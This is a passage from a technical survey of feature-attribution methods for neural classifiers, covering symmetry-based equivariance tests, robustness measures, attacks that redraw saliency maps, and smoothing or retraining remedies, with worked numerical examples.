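
With more than two classes, explaining a difference in scores requires choosing which class to compare against. The features that make a network score "dog" above "wolf" may not be the ones that make it score "dog" above "bus". Starting the backward calculation from the softmax output includes all the alternatives at once. *Reproducibility Review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that this simple change produces explanations of why the network chose one class over the others, including in vision transformers, a newer type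 of image network.

If logit gradients can take almost any form, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this implicit model. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding loss terms that made the implicit model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. Maps from networks with a better implicit model were better at finding unimportant pixels.

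Those maps also did better than the standard network's own gradients at finding pixels that the standard network didn't need. The maps came from another network, so they can't be based on the standard network's weights. Their success suggests that a map may look sensible, and even do well on pixel-removal tests, partly because it captures what the images contain. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

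### Scoring an explanation against a symmetry

The tests so far pair a change in the data or the logits with a compensating change in the network. Many networks also ignore certain transformations without any adjustment. For example, a network that classifies molecules should give the same answer whatever order the atoms are listed in, and designers can build this property into the architecture. Crabbé and van der Schaar use such symmetries to test explanations.

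Let $G$ be a finite set of transformations that the model ignores, including the one that changes nothing. Write $\rho_g x$ for the input after transformation $g$ and $e(x)$ for its explanation. The invariance score compares the explanations before and after, and the equivariance score first applies the transformation to the original explanation:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(\rho_g x),\ e(x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(\rho_g x),\ \rho_g e(x)\big]$$

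Here $s$ measures similarity. For numerical scores it is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they have no overlap. For yes-or-no explanations it is the share of matching entries.

At (3, 2.9), the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is (1, 0), and swapping the features changes it to (0, 1). The gradient's equivariance score is therefore $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, and its invariance score is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. The constant map (0, 1) has an equivariance score of 0.5 and an invariance score of 1.

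The equivariance score is suited to attributions. The invariance score is suited to lists of influential training examples and to concept detectors, which are small classifiers that detect whether a human concept is present in the network's activations. For example, listing a molecule's atoms in a different order does not add or remove a nitroso group, so a detector for nitroso groups should give the same answer.

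### When equivariance is guaranteed

For plain gradients, Crabbé and van der Schaar derive how the map changes under a transformation that the model ignores:

$$\nabla f(\rho x) = (\rho^{-1})^\top\, \nabla f(x)$$

The matrix on the right equals $\rho$ for rotations, reflections and reorderings, so gradients are equivariant under all of these, but not under stretching. For example, doubling $x_1$ and halving $x_2$ leaves the output of the model $x_1 x_2$ unchanged. This transformation moves the point (1, 1), where the gradient is (1, 1), to (2, 0.5), where the gradient is (0.5, 2). Equivariance would require a gradient of (2, 0.5) there. The gradient is still correct, because doubling a feature's scale halves the slope.

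Integrated Gradients and methods that replace one feature at a time with a baseline value are guaranteed to respect a transformation the model ignores if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged and only permutes the features. For example, shifting an image with wrapped edges or rotating it by a quarter turn only permutes its pixels.

The model $x_1 + x_2$ shows why the baseline matters. At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 2), Integrated Gradients gives (3, −1). If we swap the input to (1, 3) and keep the baseline, it gives (1, 1) instead of the expected (−1, 3). Swapping the baseline too restores (−1, 3). The same remedy works for the constant shift, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it in its equivariance proof, which applies quarter turns and reflections to both the baseline and the image. An all-black or all-zero baseline doesn't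 need the remedy, because rearranging its pixels leaves it unchanged.

The condition about permutations matters because Integrated Gradients multiplies slopes by differences, feature by feature. The model $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is invariant to all rotations. With the baseline (0, 0), the attribution at $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ is (2, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), where the attribution is also (1, 1). Equivariance would require the attribution to be $(\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$, which sums to about 2.8, but completeness requires the sum to equal the output, 2. A low score under such a rotation therefore would not show that the method had misdescribed the model.

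### What the experiments found

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanations on seven datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | whether a heartbeat is normal | shifts in time |
| Mutagenicity | whether a molecule causes mutations | reordering the atoms |
| ModelNet40 | the type of a 3D object | reordering the 1,000 points that describe it |
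| IMDb | whether a film review is positive | reordering the words |
| FashionMNIST | the type of garment in an image | shifts of the image |
| CIFAR100 | the object in a photograph | quarter turns and reflections |
| STL10 | the object in a photograph | quarter turns and reflections |

The models for the first five ignore the transformation exactly. The IMDb model, for instance, only counts words. Atoms and points have too many possible orders to try them all, so the researchers averaged over 50 random reorderings per example.

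Since these five models are exactly invariant and the transformations are permutations, any attribution score below 1 is a failure of the explanation method. Integrated Gradients met the conditions with its all-zero baseline, which permutations leave unchanged. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which have no such baseline, failed repeatedly. Gradient SHAP averages gradients computed between the input and randomly drawn baselines, and Feature Permutation replaces a feature's value with one from another example. In one case, Gradient SHAP produced clearly different maps for a T-shirt and a shifted copy, even though the model assigned both exactly the same probability.

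Some of this may be sampling noise. A method that draws new random baselines on every run can produce different maps for the same untouched image, and the equivariance score doesn't distinguish this variation from a response to the shift. The result is equally unreliable in both cases, but the remedies differ, because drawing more baselines reduces noise but doesn't correct a baseline that favours one position.

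Methods that find influential training examples from the model's loss were always invariant, because the loss depends on the input only through the model's output. Methods that compare internal activations, including the concept detectors, were invariant only when they used an invariant layer. Earlier layers encode where the heartbeat or the garment is, so a detector that uses them can give different results for different positions. Averaging an explanation over the transformations fixes this.

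### Models that are almost invariant

The photograph classifiers for CIFAR100 and STL10 are only approximately invariant to quarter turns and reflections. Their attributions were much less equivariant than those of the exactly invariant models. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that as one of these networks trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance.

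They saw the same pattern in networks for heartbeats and garments after replacing a layer that averages over all positions with one that keeps the positions separate. Training on randomly shifted examples made these networks almost invariant again, but their attributions still became much less equivariant. The researchers warn users not to assume that a method robust for an exactly invariant model will be robust for a nearly invariant one.

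A faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model may still score low on invariance, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a fast, shallow wave $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to a model's loss. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, while its slopes can change by up to $m\epsilon$, which has no limit as $m$ grows. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead expect faithful explanations of approximately invariant models to keep high scores, and they hope that their result will lead to more robust attribution methods.

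Such a wave can destroy the symmetry of a simple model. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\, x_1)$$

Swapping the features changes the output by at most 0.002. The gradient at (0, 0.5) is (11, 1), so equivariance would require a gradient of (1, 11) at (0.5, 0). The actual gradient there is about (2.5, 1), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with (1, 11). Yet both gradients are correct. At (0, 0.5), for example, raising $x_1$ by 0.00001 raises the output by about 0.00011.

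At both inputs, raising either feature by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1. So the gradient correctly describes how the model responds to minute changes but is a poor guide to how it responds to changes large enough to matter. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) is very nearly equivariant, giving (0, 0.5) at the first input and about (0.499, 0) at the second. If the ripples in real networks are like this one, the slopes really do lose equivariance, which is a reason not to use them to measure reliance.

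Ripples don't explain every case, because some methods replace whole features instead of computing gradients. The proof that these methods are equivariant assumes that the model is still invariant after a feature has been replaced. A network trained on shifted pictures of garments learns to ignore the shifts, but its response to a garment with a blank patch may still depend on where in the frame the patch falls. The attribution would then change with position because the model's response does, so it would describe the model correctly, though on out-of-distribution inputs.

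Two papers from 2026 fit the view that part of the inconsistency comes from the model. *HiLRP* (2026) adapts LRP to vision transformers and proves that its maps are equivariant when the network's calculations follow the shift exactly. It then tests the method on Swin-T, a pretrained transformer that divides images into windows and follows shifts only approximately in its internal calculations. Under shifts by whole windows, the rank correlation between the expected and actual maps was about 0.90 for HiLRP, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. Consistency was lower when the shift disturbed the network's calculations more. An edge detector would not show this pattern, because its maps follow the image regardless of what the network does. The higher correlation alone does not show that HiLRP is more faithful than the gradient, since a rippled function has gradients that really are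 inconsistent.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) attributes the problem more directly to the network. It argues that earlier work, including that of Crabbé and van der Schaar, treats the model as fixed and so can't correct one that has learned to use different evidence when the picture moves. Its method trains the model to have equivariant attributions.

*DAVE* (2026), by contrast, changes the explanation. It separates the gradient of a vision transformer into components and suppresses those that do not follow small transformations of the image, on the grounds that predictions barely change under such transformations. This removes artefacts, but if a network's response depends on position, the discarded components may accurately reflect that.

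An intervention can help decide between these diagnoses. Suppose the map for a T-shirt highlights the collar and the map for a shifted copy highlights the sleeve. We can blank out the collar in both pictures, then the sleeve in both, and compare how much the output falls. If the collar matters more in one position and the sleeve in the other, the maps reflect an inconsistent model. If the falls are the same in both positions, at least one map is wrong about the effect of changes of that size.

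## Why do small input changes alter explanations?

We know how an attribution should respond to a shift or reordering, but we have no such rule for camera noise, which changes every pixel by a different amount. Researchers usually expect that a change too small to affect the prediction should hardly affect the explanation either.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this expectation into a number. For an attribution method $e$ and an input $x$, they search a small ball around $x$ for the neighbour $x'$ that maximises the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

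$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which in calculus limits how fast a function can change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

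The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz measure differ. At (3, 2.9) the gradient is (1, 0), and it jumps to (0, 1) when the input crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$, about 0.07 away. The jump has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so within a radius of 0.1, max-sensitivity is 1.41 and the Lipschitz measure is about $1.41/0.07 = 20$. At (3, 2.999) the line is a hundred times closer, so the Lipschitz measure rises to 2,000 while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. Gradients of ReLU networks jump in the same way, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity.

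Both measures are still in use. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports them for six network architectures. But neither measures faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map has a perfect max-sensitivity of zero.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a small neural network trained on the same kind of two-dimensional data. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly identical image that changed a network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but had a very different gradient map. With handwritten digits, random noise was enough to change the explanations, and LIME's changed the most.

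### Attacks that redraw the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) had already searched for such changes in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They let each pixel change by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 and required the predicted class to stay the same. Their algorithm adjusted the pixels step by step in whatever direction altered the map most, for example by lowering the scores of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels.

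On 512 photographs, the attack greatly changed the maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that compares activations with those for a reference input). Confidence in the prediction barely changed. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

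Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. Given a network $g$, an explanation method $h$ and a target map $h^t$, they looked for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation map towards the target, and the second keeps the network's outputs close to their original values. An image of a dog could then receive the explanation for an image of a cat. The attack worked on all six methods tested, including LRP and Guided Backpropagation. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Kindermans and colleagues had to change the biases in the network's first layer to make a cat appear in the explanation, whereas this attack leaves the network unchanged. It also worked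 on PatternAttribution, which had resisted their manipulation.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried random changes of the same size, after which the original and new explanations shared less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that under this measure a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. They count a top pixel as matched if it lies close to a top pixel of the other map. Under Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits, the overlap for Integrated Gradients was about 40%, but allowing a one-pixel displacement raised it to over 90%. For random changes to ImageNet photographs, allowing three pixels raised the overlap from 38% to 79% for plain gradients and from 26% to 71% for Integrated Gradients.

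Some of that increase is automatic. A three-pixel allowance puts a window of 49 pixels around each top pixel. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their windows would cover about 62% of it, so an unrelated map would score about 0.62, compared with 0.02 without the allowance. Top pixels in real maps are more clustered, so their chance level is probably lower, but 0.79 is still weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

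Kamath and colleagues also report that 70% of responses in a survey agreed with their measure rather than with plain overlap. They counted a response as agreement if the person saw no difference between the maps or preferred the map of the altered image. The survey therefore measures plausibility, or how the maps look to people. Their objection weakens the claim that random noise destroys saliency maps, but it doesn't explain why a highlight would move from a truck to a cloud.

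### Why a small step can turn the gradient

With two features, the inputs that give the same output form a curve, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this contour, so its direction changes where the contour bends.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the contour at height 3 has a right-angled corner at (3, 3), where the lines $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 3$ meet. Moving around the corner from (3, 2.99) to (2.99, 3) leaves the output at 3 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An attacker who wants to change the map without changing the prediction needs to find a bend like this nearby. ReLU networks have many such bends because their contours are made of flat pieces that meet at an angle.

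Dombrowski and colleagues made the argument precise by replacing each ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$. It is close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and becomes rounder as $\beta$ falls. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. As long as the gradient doesn't get too close to zero,

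$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance along the contour, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its greatest curvature and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

In the example, we can write the maximum as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and round the ReLU, which makes the contour's greatest curvature $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 1000$, the gradient still turns almost all the way from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the two points. With $\beta = 1$, it only moves from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), but the function's output also changes, to about 3.69 instead of 3 at (3, 2.99).

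Images are especially vulnerable because an attacker can change many pixels at once. Ghorbani and colleagues show this for a model that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ and passes it through a curved function. Changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon$ times the total of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and $w$ has length 1, that total is 10 for 100 pixels and 100 for 10,000, so the same barely visible $\epsilon$ changes the sum ten times as much for the larger image.

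In this simple model, the attack also changes the output, and it multiplies every feature's score by the same factor, so the features keep their ranking. In deeper networks, the input direction that changes the map most differs from the one that changes the output most, so an attacker can change the map without changing the output much.

### Is the explanation or the network at fault?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute these changes to the explanation, arguing that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. Ghorbani and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting this stability. A clinician might use a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, and would be alarmed if the map for an indistinguishable scan highlighted a different place.

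Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the original and new gradient maps to the network itself, and do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. The attack creates a new input, and the new map is correct for that input. Yeh and colleagues likewise warn that an explanation may be sensitive because the model is, and that suppressing the explanation's sensitivity could make it less faithful.

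Several researchers have tried to measure the stability of explanations without counting changes caused by the network itself. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two inputs as similar only if the logits for the predicted class are also close, because a network can classify similar images differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the random noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06.

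Close logits don't settle the matter, though, because the gradient of the maximum is right to differ between (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3).

As with the rippled function earlier, the answer depends on how large a change the explanation is supposed to describe. At (3, 2.99), raising $x_1$ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, and raising $x_2$ by 0.001 does nothing, as the gradient (1, 0) implies. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.09, even though the gradient's second component is 0. An explanation for changes of 0.1 would give slopes of 1 and 0.9. After the step to (2.99, 3), the slopes would be 0.9 and 1, so this explanation would be both accurate and stable.

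Sarpong and Commey similarly describe a tension between fidelity at a single input and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the function it explains, it must have high infidelity (their measure of error in predicting the effects of chosen input changes) at some nearby input.

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the answer depends on the user's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including background noise that varies from image to image. But a user who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data should want only the stable influences, and may need an explanation more robust than the model. Understanding the phenomenon is partly about causes in the world rather than what the model relies on.

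### Bounds for methods that remove features

SHAP, LIME and occlusion (which covers one part of the input at a time) compare outputs with and without certain features, so they don't use slopes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that this limits how much their attributions can change. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. For Shapley values computed from $d$ features with a fixed baseline,

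$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\; \|x - x'\|$$

The same bound holds for occlusion, and also if we fill in missing features independently of the known ones.

For the maximum function, $L$ is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (1.505, 1.495) at (3, 2.99) and (1.495, 1.505) at (2.99, 3). They change by 0.014, which is within the bound of 0.04, while the gradient changes by 1.41. A comparable guarantee for gradients would require the slopes to change gradually, which they don't at a corner.

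If we instead fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. In the data from the beginning, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ is exactly 3 when $x_1$ is 3 and exactly 3.01 when $x_1$ is 3.01. These two distributions don't overlap, however close the two values of $x_1$ are, so no finite $M$ exists and the theorem gives no bound. The attribution for $2x_1$ still changes smoothly, from (3, 3) to (3.01, 3.01).

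Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative. A 224 by 224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ input numbers, so $2\sqrt{d}$ is about 776. They conclude that attribution robustness "in some sense reduces to model robustness", because no sensible choice of method can make the factor in front of $L$ very small.

### Different answers for the same input

These bounds seem to conflict with experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found that methods that query the model are less stable than gradient-based ones. One likely reason is that the main theorem assumes that explanations are calculated exactly, while LIME and SHAP usually estimate them from random samples.

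*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) calls LIME unstable by design. Each run draws new altered copies of the input and fits a new formula, so a feature's score can change in size or even in sign. SHAP varies because trying every set of features usually takes too much computation, so it samples some of them.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measured this variation in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They took 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets, such as medical records, and ran each method 50 times per case. For each pair of features, they measured how much the two distributions of scores overlapped, then counted how many of the top-ranked features could be reliably told apart.

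On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time. For the random forest model, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's in 74% of cases for heart disease, 96% for mobile phones and 100% for the other two datasets. LIME's count was at least as high as SHAP's in 0% to 36% of cases.

A low count does not always indicate a poor method, since two features may matter almost equally. A repeatable answer can also be wrong. For $2x_1$, SHAP can return (3, 3) every time or (6, 0) every time, depending on how it fills in unknown features, and (3, 3) gives half the credit to a feature the model does not use.

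Some explanation methods use randomness, as Gradient SHAP does in choosing baselines, so their explanations can differ between runs on the same input. This complicates tests that alter the input, because some of the difference between explanations may come from the randomness. Running the method twice on the original input shows how much of the difference would have appeared anyway.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

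Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*) tested four attribution methods on about 70,000 images and four networks. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it by half, added noise or compressed it heavily. They compared the explanations from before and after the change only if the network's top class stayed the same. This filter is sensible because an explanation should be able to change when the prediction does.

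The score is the average of three numbers: structural similarity, agreement between the rankings of all the pixels, and overlap between the 100 highest values. The results for ImageNet were:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
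| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar measure rank agreement by rescaling the correlation $\rho$ to $(\rho+1)/2$, so two unrelated maps get 0.5. LIME's 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, which makes it hard to accept their view that LIME preserves the ranking comparatively well. They also do not describe rerunning LIME on the unaltered image, so LIME's score mixes the effect of the alteration with the ordinary variation between LIME runs.

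The filter removed most of the data. On average, it kept only 0.1% of predictions after the 20-pixel shift, 0.8% after brightening and 1.0% after compression, but about a third after rotation or noise. The comparison of alterations is therefore mainly between rotation and noise, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge.

The classifiers were also poorly suited to two of the three datasets. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in 10 classes, the networks kept their final layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, which contains everyday scenes, the networks were given a new final layer with 80 outputs but were not trained on the dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar reply that both images in a pair go through the same final layer. This makes the comparison consistent, but the maps still explain predictions that mean little.

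Some of the reported figures contradict each other. The average survival rate for ImageNet is reported as 63.3%, but the highest rates reported for the five alterations average only 41%. The smallest group of surviving pairs is reported to contain 553, but at most 0.6% of predictions survived the shift in any setting, or 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images. The exact scores may therefore be unreliable.

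Rotation creates a more basic problem because the method, as described, compares the maps of the original and rotated images pixel by pixel without realigning them. When an image turns by 15 degrees, a feature 100 pixels from the centre moves about 26 pixels. A faithful map must show the feature in its new position, which lowers the map's score. An equivariance score would rotate the original map before comparing the two. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests using only noise overestimate robustness, because maps scored lower after geometric changes, but at least part of that difference comes from the failure to realign the maps.

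### How blur makes a map stable

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM leads because its coarse map acts as an "implicit low-pass filter", which removes fine detail. In a network such as ResNet-50, Grad-CAM computes a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a highlight can move several pixels with little effect on the map.

Suppose two maps of a row of nine pixels are zero everywhere except for a single 1, which is in the fourth position in one map and the fifth in the other. The correlation between the maps is −0.125, and their top pixels differ. If we replace each value by the average of itself and its two neighbours, the first map has one third in positions 3 to 5 and the second has one third in positions 4 to 6. Two of the three highlighted pixels now coincide, and the correlation rises to 0.5. The averaging uses no information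 about the model, and it would raise the correlation just as much if both maps highlighted the wrong part of the image.

Kamath and colleagues prove more generally that averaging each pixel over a square window never increases the distance between two maps. The difference between the averaged maps is the average of the original differences, and positive and negative differences partly cancel.

A method that highlighted the same spot in the centre of every image would get a perfect score of 1 in the suite, well above Grad-CAM's 0.72. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that a perfectly stable method may still consistently highlight irrelevant features. Averaging the Integrated Gradients maps over the same 32-pixel cells and scoring them again could show how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from blur.

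## Does averaging or training for consistency make explanations more faithful?

Researchers have tried more deliberate remedies for unstable explanations than blurring. They either average the explanations over several versions of the input, without changing the model, or retrain the model so that its explanations vary less.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. They reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. Their method adds random noise $z_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

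$$\hat e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + z_i)$$

They got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples.

For the rippled function $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$, the gradient at (0, 0.5) is (11, 1). If we average the gradient over noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the ripples cancel and the result approaches (1, 1), which correctly predicts the effect of changes of about 0.1. Fifty samples would not be enough, because the slopes for $x_1$ range from −9 to 11 and their average would typically still be off by about 1.

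The right amount of noise depends on the size of the input changes we want to describe. At (3, 1), the output of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does not change with $x_2$ until $x_2$ has risen by 2. SmoothGrad gives (1, 0) there with $\sigma = 0.1$ but about (0.56, 0.44) with $\sigma = 10$. As the noise grows, the map approaches (0.5, 0.5) at every input. This makes it more stable, but it also gives $x_2$ weight at inputs where small changes in $x_2$ have no effect.

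With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, the original averaged over the noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that smoothing methods explain a surrogate for the network, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap".

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged their maps by eye on 200 images. They checked, for example, whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which tests plausibility. They also admitted that the scattered pixels in ordinary gradient maps might matter to the network's output.

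Yeh and colleagues did measure faithfulness separately from stability. Their infidelity score is the average squared error in the effects that an explanation $e$ predicts for chosen input changes $I$:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(e, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top e(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For the rippled function and a change of 0.1 in $x_1$, the gradient predicts a change of 1.1 but the actual change is about 0.1, so the squared error is about 1. The smoothed map's error is almost zero. In most of their experiments, modest smoothing lowered both infidelity and max-sensitivity. They also prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity is a weighted average of Integrated Gradients, with weights that depend on the chosen changes. Averaging can therefore make an explanation more faithful if it matches the changes of interest.

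Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, report that smoothing increases stability but reduces fidelity. They use "fidelity" differently, to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map. By that definition, going from (11, 1) to (1, 1) on the rippled function is a loss of fidelity.

Their stability measure also differs from the earlier ones because it compares maps from separately trained networks. They trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the networks' maps for the same test images. Smoothing raised the structural similarity of the gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227 and the overlap of their top 500 pixels (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) from 0.061 to 0.122. For Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, structural similarity fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846. Someone studying the photographs would welcome more agreement,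 but the two networks may rely on different features, in which case their maps should differ.

Adding noise can also introduce errors. A white pixel already has the highest possible value, so about half of its noisy copies are above the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such invalid inputs.

Averaging also does not remove an error that every copy shares. Kindermans and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the methods in their constant-shift test and found that it passes exactly when the underlying method does. For the neuron with $w = 2$, gradient times input still averages to 1 before the shift and −1 after it, because the noise cancels out.

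### Averaging over transformations

If a model ignores a set of transformations, we can average over those instead of noise. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the averaged explanation as

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} e(\rho_g x)$$

The set $G$ must be a group, which means that combining any two of its transformations gives a transformation in $G$, and that every transformation in $G$ can be undone by one in $G$. For example, rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group.

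To see that the average is invariant, first transform the input by some $h$ in $G$. Each term becomes $e(\rho_g \rho_h x) = e(\rho_k x)$, where $k$ is the combination of $h$ and then $g$. As $g$ runs through the group, $k$ also takes every value in it exactly once. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different order:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(\rho_h x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} e(\rho_k x) = e_{\text{inv}}(x)$$

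This fails when the set of transformations is incomplete. If we average over rotations by 0, 15 and 30 degrees and then rotate the image by 15 degrees, the average covers 15, 30 and 45 degrees instead.

The proof uses no property of $e$, so it holds for any starting explanation, including random scores fixed in advance for each input. In experiments with concept detectors for heartbeats and garments, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that invariance rose with the number of transformations averaged and became perfect when they used them all. The proof guarantees this perfect invariance even if the detectors are wrong, and the experiments did not measure faithfulness.

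A saliency map should be equivariant, so we have to transform each map back before averaging:

$$e_{\text{equiv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \rho_g^{-1}\, e(\rho_g x)$$

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 1), the gradient is (1, 0), and after swapping the features it is (0, 1). Averaging these directly gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer shows which feature was larger. If we swap the second gradient's entries back before averaging, both gradients are (1, 0), and the average is correct. Applying the same procedure to the swapped map from earlier, which exchanges the gradient's two entries, gives an equivariant but wrong answer of (0, 1).

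Averaging helps when the error differs between transformed copies of the input. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (3, 1), Integrated Gradients with the asymmetric baseline (0, 2) gives attributions of (3, −1) for the original input and (1, 1) for the swapped one. If we swap the second attributions back and average, we get (2, 0), the same result as with the symmetric baseline (1, 1).

Crabbé and van der Schaar advise enforcing invariance only if the model itself is invariant. The model $2x_1$, for example, is not invariant to swapping its two features. Its gradient is (2, 0) at every input. Averaging this gradient with its swapped copy, (0, 2), gives (1, 1), which assigns half of the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

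### Retraining for consistent attributions

The map (1, 1) would be correct for a different model, $x_1 + x_2$. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in all the data, this model makes the same predictions there as $2x_1$, so we could replace the original with it without losing accuracy. The new model's gradient is both faithful and equivariant. But it would not explain why an applicant was refused a loan based on the output of $2x_1$, because it describes only the new model. Every method that retrains the model has this limitation, even if accuracy stays the same.

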